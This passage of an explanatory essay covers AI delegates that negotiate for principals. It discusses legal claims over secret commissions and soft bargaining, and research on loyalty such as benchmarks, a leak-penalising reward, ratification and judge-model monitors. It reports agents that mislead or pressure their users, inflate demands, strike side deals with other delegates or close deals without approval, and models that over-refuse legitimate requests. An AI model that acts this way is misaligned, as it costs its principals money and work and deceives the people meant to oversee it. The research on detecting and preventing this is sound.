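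Riedl and Desai explain how a provider could arrange this without the user noticing. Companies add a system prompt to each conversation, which is a set of instructions that the user does not see. OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the February 2025 version that Riedl and Desai discuss, ranked a platform's instructions above a developer's, and both above the user's. This ranking is reasonable when an assistant represents a shop and declines to discuss a competitor's product, but it also lets the provider put a seller first when the assistant represents the shopper.

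If the provider is a fiduciary, this is an ordinary secret commission. In England, the user could claim the commission from the provider or the seller without proving that the cheaper offer existed. If she had lost more than the commission, she could claim her actual loss instead. She could also cancel the purchase, though she would normally have to return what she bought. The main obstacle is finding out about the commission. Riedl and Desai note that a bank may reverse a card payment if a delegate exceeded its authority, but a user who sees a purchase at $450 has no reason to ask for a reversal.

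Prosecution is possible but less certain. Under the British Act, a prosecutor could argue that accepting the commission itself breached the good faith that users expect, without showing that the delegate made a worse choice. In England and Wales, the case would need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions or the Director of the Serious Fraud Office. Few cases over a $25 loss are likely to get that far unless someone shows that a provider has caused many thousands of them.

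If the provider is not a fiduciary, the user's claim would depend on contract or consumer law, and she might have to prove her loss. She would have to base the claim on what the provider told her. Claiming to search the whole market while favouring sellers that pay it could be misleading, as the false description of a lender panel was in Mr Johnson's case.

### Favours that nobody can spend

Suppose instead that the seller's delegate takes $800 off a car, and the buyer's delegate in return gives it a high score on a list that only other AI delegates read. The score does not bring either provider any money or customers. This is a side contract that leaves the seller $800 worse off, but bribery law has almost nothing to apply to, because no person or company received anything in exchange for the discount. The buyer did save $800, but that saving is the discount itself, and a bribe would be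 something given in exchange for it.

German law has a broad concept of immaterial benefit, but this does not fill the gap, because a person must still receive the benefit. The seller also could not ask a court to order the profit handed over, as the hotel investors did, because nobody made a profit.

The result changes if the score has a use outside the list. If the seller's provider advertises its high scores to attract customers, it has received a commercial advantage. If a manager at the buyer's provider designed the scheme to win cheaper cars, that manager arguably offered an advantage to the other company through its software. The delegates' messages could be identical in all these cases, so an investigator would need to examine how the companies used the scores.

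The seller may still have a claim against his provider. It sold him a negotiating service, and a delegate that trades $800 of his money for a meaningless score has served him badly. He could bring the same kind of claim if the delegate had given the $800 away for nothing.

### A delegate that is merely soft

A delegate that concedes too much without receiving anything has not taken a bribe, so the client has to show that the provider failed to use reasonable care and skill. That is a claim in contract or negligence. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, but English law allows them where a business took responsibility for a task and the client relied on it, which probably covers a negotiating service.

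Product liability fits less well, because it mainly deals with defective goods that injure people or damage property. The European Union's new directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but losing money on a bad bargain is not by itself grounds for a claim under it. American courts also generally reject product-liability claims for financial loss alone.

A client who sues for negligence or breach of contract has to prove what the poor service cost him, which he doesn't have to do under the cigar rules. Some failures are easy to prove. In Li and Shi's used-car example, the seller told her agent not to reveal her $12,000 minimum or accept less, but it revealed the minimum and sold the car for $11,500. She can point to two broken instructions and a $500 shortfall.

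The seller who got $10,200 for a car he would have sold for $10,000 has a harder case, because his delegate followed its instructions. He would need evidence that a reasonably competent delegate would have got more from this buyer, and courts have no settled standard for how well an AI negotiator should perform. Rerunning the negotiation with other models could help, but it might cost more than the $800 at stake. The provider's terms may also limit what he can recover.

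A provider that deliberately makes its delegates bargain less hard may run into the duty of loyalty, even if no bribe is involved. Riedl and Desai imagine a delegate that buys a more expensive record player because the seller supports a campaign against animal cruelty, a cause the developer trained the model to value. Nobody has paid for the choice, but they argue that a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. They consider it unresolved whether the company would be liable. English law also bars a fiduciary from acting for the benefit of a third person without the principal's informed consent.

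The same reasoning could apply to secret instructions to be fair. In Anthropic's book trial, some agents were instructed to make sure everybody got a book they liked. A commercial provider that secretly gave its delegates such an instruction would be spending its clients' money on the people they were bargaining with. The provider would have no commission to hand over, so the clients would have to prove how much the instruction had cost them.

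## Keeping delegates loyal

A lawsuit can at best recover money that a delegate has already given away. Developers and principals can try to prevent the loss by changing the delegate's instructions or training, by involving the principal more, or by changing how a deal becomes binding. Most remedies researchers have tried on AI agents address leaks and soft bargaining. Researchers have studied side contracts much less, partly because testing them requires a delegate that stands to gain from one.

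### Seven rules for dealing with a stranger

PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's test of loyalty, has 75 tasks in which a language model acts for one person while talking to another. The other person may probe for secrets, flatter the model or invent deadlines. Some tasks contain no secret. In one, an amateur baker wants a colleague to have a sourdough recipe, and the model fails if it withholds the recipe or adds needless warnings about food safety. Without tasks like this, a model could score well by refusing every request.

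Li and Shi ran 36 of the tasks on 13 models under three sets of instructions, for 108 conversations per model. They count a conversation as harmful if the agent reveals its principal's limit, acts against its principal, says something false or refuses a legitimate request. Nine models did harm in at most 20% of conversations, and GLM-4.6 did so in 46%. The other three, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, did harm in 53.6% to 75.3%, nearly always by refusing. These three leaked a secret in 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine least harmful models, so a test that counted only leaks would have ranked them as the most loyal.

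To reduce these failures, Li and Shi read more than 50 bad conversations and wrote a prompt with seven rules. It describes the counterpart as an adversarial stranger whose claims the agent cannot verify. The agent must not reveal private information or even that it exists, so it must decline without naming what it is withholding. Saying that it can't share a client's medical history, for example, reveals that there is one. Its offers must stay strictly inside its principal's limit, and it must keep any permission to concede in reserve. Under the remaining rules, it must follow specific instructions exactly, hold its position when the other side repeats a demand, and stay firm without inventing facts.

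The prompt addresses leaks and giving in to pressure, and its effect depended on the model. Harm fell from 25% to 12% with Qwen3-32B but rose from 11% to 19% with Claude Opus. Across the nine better models, the prompt's rules made no significant difference. The three models that already refused too much mostly got worse, with GPT-5 mini's rate rising from 44% to 76%.

The rules also led agents to treat their own principals as strangers. This happened nine times in a separate set of 12 tasks, such as helping a principal draft her own performance review. Adding a one-line label to each message, saying whether it came from the principal or a third party, reduced the number to three. The label takes almost no work to add, since the software already has a separate channel for each person.

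The same prompt did more harm than good in Liu's tests, where a refusal can cost the principal a refund. With the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B breached its duties less often but reached a deal in only 26% of negotiations, down from 59%. Its rate of faithful success, which requires the right outcome and no breach, fell by 7 percentage points. A checklist of an agent's legal duties made no significant difference.

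### Fewer leaks, more refusals

If a model's weights are public, a developer can train the rules into it instead of repeating them in every prompt. Li and Shi gave the rules to Qwen3-32B, then used distillation to train the smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate it by assigning the same probabilities to each next token. Harmful conversations fell from an average of 47.8 out of 108 to 39.2. When a second judge model scored the same conversations, the number fell only from 42.6 to 41.4, which could be chance.

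Li and Shi's main finding is that they could reduce leaks only by accepting more refusals of the principal's own requests, and reduce refusals only by accepting more leaks. After one round of training, the small model leaked in 13 of 108 conversations and refused legitimate requests in 32. A second round cut the leaks to 9 but raised the refusals to 35. By the fifth round, refusals were back to 32 and leaks had risen to 19. Neither reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, nor four times as much training data removed the trade-off, and they conclude that it is structural.

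A spam filter has the same problem. A stricter setting catches more spam but blocks more genuine mail, while a better filter can reduce both errors. Li and Shi's results show that their methods mostly changed the setting. The results are weaker evidence that no better filter exists. One result also fits the theory poorly. When they trained a Llama model the same way, leaks fell from 9 to 7 between the second and third rounds, and refusals fell from 20 to 15. These counts come from single runs and may be noise, but some of the changes in the Qwen model may be noise too.

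Li and Shi also cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This trade-off is between honesty and bargaining skill, so it does not confirm the one between leaks and refusals. But it suggests a risk in training models to bargain harder, since a delegate that deceives counterparts may also deceive its principal.

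### Rewarding replies that help without revealing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models with a reward that counts both errors. Their LoyalAgent-Bench contains 10,298 examples, including rent negotiations, consumer disputes and applications to institutions. The model under training writes eight replies to a counterpart's message. A second model, which has no access to the principal's private information, reads each reply and lists the secrets it can infer. A judge model then scores how much the reply gave away and how well it served the principal. The reward is

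R = U − 0.5L

where U is the reply's usefulness to the principal and L is the share of the protected information that the second model could recover, with more weight on the most damaging facts. Both run from 0 to 1. Training strengthens the replies that score above the average of their group.

Suppose a seller asks a buyer's delegate what the buyer can afford. With invented scores, three possible replies might compare like this.

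| Reply | U | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the budget and asks about delivery | 0.67 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Refuses to discuss the purchase | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Makes a low offer and asks about delivery | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The refusal beats the leak, but the useful reply beats both, so the model has a reason to learn something better than silence.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with others on the small model Qwen3-4B.

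| Treatment | Protected information leaked | Usefulness to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 52.5% |
| Li and Shi's seven rules | 51.0% | 36.2% |
| Li and Shi's distillation | 29.2% | 38.7% |
| Training on short stories | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| Training with the reward above | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Training on short stories unrelated to loyalty cut leaks largely because it made the model's replies short and unhelpful. When asked to arrange an urgent heart examination, one story-trained model replied that it was not a medical professional. The model trained with the reward gave evasive replies less than 2% of the time. It made false or misleading statements about as rarely as before the training, in no more than 3.1% of replies.

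The second model's guesses were important. When Huang and colleagues removed them and had the judge look only for secrets on a list, the trained model leaked 41.6%. When the opponent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which the model had not faced in training, 86.5% of the reduction in leaks remained.

To see whether this training escapes the trade-off, Huang and colleagues ran their model on PrincipalBench's 36 core tasks.

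| Model | Leaks | Refusals of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, after Li and Shi's distillation | 12.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after Huang and colleagues' training | 10.2% | 11.1% |

On these tasks, a model half the size of Li and Shi's distilled model did better on both measures, even though Li and Shi had placed theirs on the boundary of what was achievable. Nearly all of the gain was in refusals. Leaks fell by only two conversations in 108, and the trained model still leaked in one conversation out of ten. Huang and colleagues do not give results for the 25 tasks that Li and Shi kept out of training. The distilled model's rate of harm was about 10 points higher on those tasks.

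Their method also has a trade-off. Another part of LoyalAgent-Bench tests whether an agent still picks the right option for its principal when someone mixes misleading claims into the evidence. Raising the penalty for leaks from 0.25 to 0.5 cut leaks from 49.8% to 25.8%, but the share of correct choices fell from 71.4% to 62.4%. More practice on leaks recovered only part of that loss.

### A principal who stays involved

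A principal can also reduce soft bargaining by taking part in the negotiation. In the PRESENT experiment, Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with and without a simulated user, across seven games and eight models. The experiment's versions show how much of the user's time is needed.

| What the user does | Change in payout | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
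| Gives guidance throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Gives guidance at the start, then stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Gives only stock replies | −0.3% | 8.6% |

One conversation at the start accounted for about half the gain. After that, a principal who keeps answering questions gets more money but also more false reports. Agents that misled their users did no better than those that did not, so the misconduct does not explain the extra money. Misconduct ranged from 50% of games with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra, so a principal may be able to avoid most of it by choosing a different model.

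Agents that could consult a user made an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents that could not, and mostly conceded in smaller steps. They also exaggerated their users' demands more often. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to turn it into a minimum, but the agent told the counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such claims rose from 2.9% of negotiations to 17.4% but had little connection with payouts. A counterpart who believes such a claim may walk away from terms that the principal would have accepted.

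### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Simulated users never get tired or insist on having their own way. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 real people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Qian and colleagues had used the same game to compare people with language models. Each person played three games. In one, an AI adviser proposed each move and the player could change it. In another, an AI coach commented on the move the player had chosen. In the third, the player could hand a turn over to an AI delegate but could not veto its move. Gemini 2.5 Flash played all three roles, and players could always ignore it.

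| Role of the AI | People who preferred it | Change in the group's gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 |

The remaining 21.4% preferred to play without AI. The last column gives the change in the share of the largest possible gain, compared with groups in an earlier study who had no AI. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10).

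Zhu and colleagues argue that people wasted the AI's good offers by editing or ignoring them. Of those who asked the adviser for an offer, 29.4% changed it before sending it, most often by making the trade smaller. Only 30.5% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But other players accepted nearly as many AI offers in the adviser games as in the delegate games, and those offers were nearly as valuable. The larger difference, which editing cannot explain, was that the offers people made without help were better in the delegate games. The adviser and coach also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving people less time to think.

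In the delegate games, participants who never let the AI make an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did, so the higher total did not go mainly to the people who delegated. Participants chose whether to delegate, so those who never did may have been better players. Even so, a delegate that raises the group's total may do more for its counterparts than for its principal.

### Approval before a deal binds

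Ratification requires a principal to approve a deal before it takes effect. It can prevent only losses that the principal can recognise, so a side contract between delegates can still succeed.

Pan and colleagues tested ratification and disclosure on four of their models, again compared with agents that had no user.

| Arrangement | Change in payout | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
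|---|---|---|
| User must approve the deal | +24.0% | 13.4% |
| User must approve and can read the delegates' messages | +22.2% | 13.9% |
| User gives guidance but does not approve the deal | +22.5% | 4.3% |

Removing the approval step cut misconduct by about two-thirds and reduced payouts only slightly. An agent that needs approval has to describe the deal to its principal, and it can misdescribe it. But a principal who gives up approval also gives up her chance to stop a bad deal. She might keep the approval step with less risk of being misled if ordinary software, rather than the agent, copied the exact terms and the last few offers onto a form. Pan and colleagues did not test this.

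Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the AI's move goes ahead unless the user blocks it in time. This would take the user less effort than approving every step, but they have not tested it either. A user who felt obliged to check every move would save little time.

Telling a delegate to get approval first is not enough. The 17 models in Liu's main test accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Liu then added a program to check each binding step of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals. The program did not read the model's messages, so the leaks continued. Faithful success did not improve significantly.

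### Reading the whole exchange

Side contracts and false reports both depend on the principal not finding out, so disclosing the full exchange should discourage them. But Pan and colleagues' agents misled simulated users who could read every message about as often as those who could not, and disclosure did not raise payouts. A person with a long log to read may do worse than the simulated users.

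Another program could read the log instead. In the same study, a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified misconduct by comparing what each agent told its user with what had happened in the negotiation. On 20 negotiations that a researcher had also labelled, it scored 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A principal could run such a check before approving a deal. It would miss favours that the delegates arranged elsewhere or repaid in another client's negotiation. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since someone has to store a record that may contain both principals' limits.

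### Rewards and a mix of models

Tying a delegate's reward to the principal's outcome changes the delegate's stake. In the economic theory, such a reward prevents a side contract if it is worth at least as much to the delegate as the bribe. For AI delegates, the reward can be either the score in training or the payment that the operating company receives. Huang and colleagues tied the training score to a judge's estimate of the principal's benefit, with good results. No published experiment appears to have changed how an operator earns its money and measured how its delegates then bargain, although a side contract for gain is most likely to begin there.

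Using different models on the two sides targets shared biases and any understanding between copies, but researchers have tested it only indirectly. In Yao and colleagues' game about sharing materials, pairs of different models earned more together than pairs of copies when their goals conflicted most, but neither model had a principal. Pan and colleagues always used the same model on both sides, so their results cannot show whether using different models would help.

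Li and Shi's distilled model failed its principal in 33 of 108 conversations when Claude Sonnet played the counterpart, 38 with GPT-5 and 49 with Gemini 3 Flash. A delegate that looks loyal against one model may be less loyal against another. If one model is stronger, mixing models also benefits its principal at the other's expense, as in Anthropic's Project Deal. A principal can also choose only her own delegate.

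### Would tougher delegates lose the joint gains?

Delegation is worthwhile partly because two delegates can find trades that their principals would miss. If every delegate became tougher and more secretive, some of those trades might disappear.

Pan and colleagues found that an active user raised payouts by 35.8% in a game about the price of a single item and by 25.9% in one about dividing $100. In two games about sharing several kinds of goods, where the players could gain by trading what each valued less, the changes were +1.0% and −0.7%, and neither was significant. Harder bargaining therefore raised payouts when one side could take money from the other, but it didn't lead to new trades or clearly prevent existing ones. Only one side had a user in the main experiment, so if both sides had one, much of the gain on price would probably cancel out.

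Extreme toughness does destroy deals. Liu included a simple program that never conceded, and its counterpart walked away in 97% of negotiations. Human negotiators who cared about both sides but were reluctant to yield showed that a delegate can be firm without going that far.

Secrecy is a harder problem because revealing the same fact can help or hurt the principal. In the machinery negotiation, a delegate can hide its principal's limit but reveal her priorities, which could lead either to the 8–8 trade or to a worse deal for her. Huang and colleagues built their negotiation examples so that the agent never needed the protected facts to complete its task, so their trained models learned to withhold information that was safe to withhold. No one has tested whether such a model would also hide the priorities that make a trade possible.

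A delegate can get around this by offering a choice between packages that are worth the same to its principal. In the machinery example, the buyer values delivery at 8 points and payment at 3. Her delegate could offer to take all of the delivery issue and give up payment, or to take all of the payment issue and five-eighths of delivery. Each package is worth 8 points to her. The first gives the seller 8 points and the second only about 1, so the seller's delegate will choose the first, and both principals get the good trade. The seller's delegate could work out from the two offers how the buyer weighs delivery against payment, but not the worst terms she would accept.
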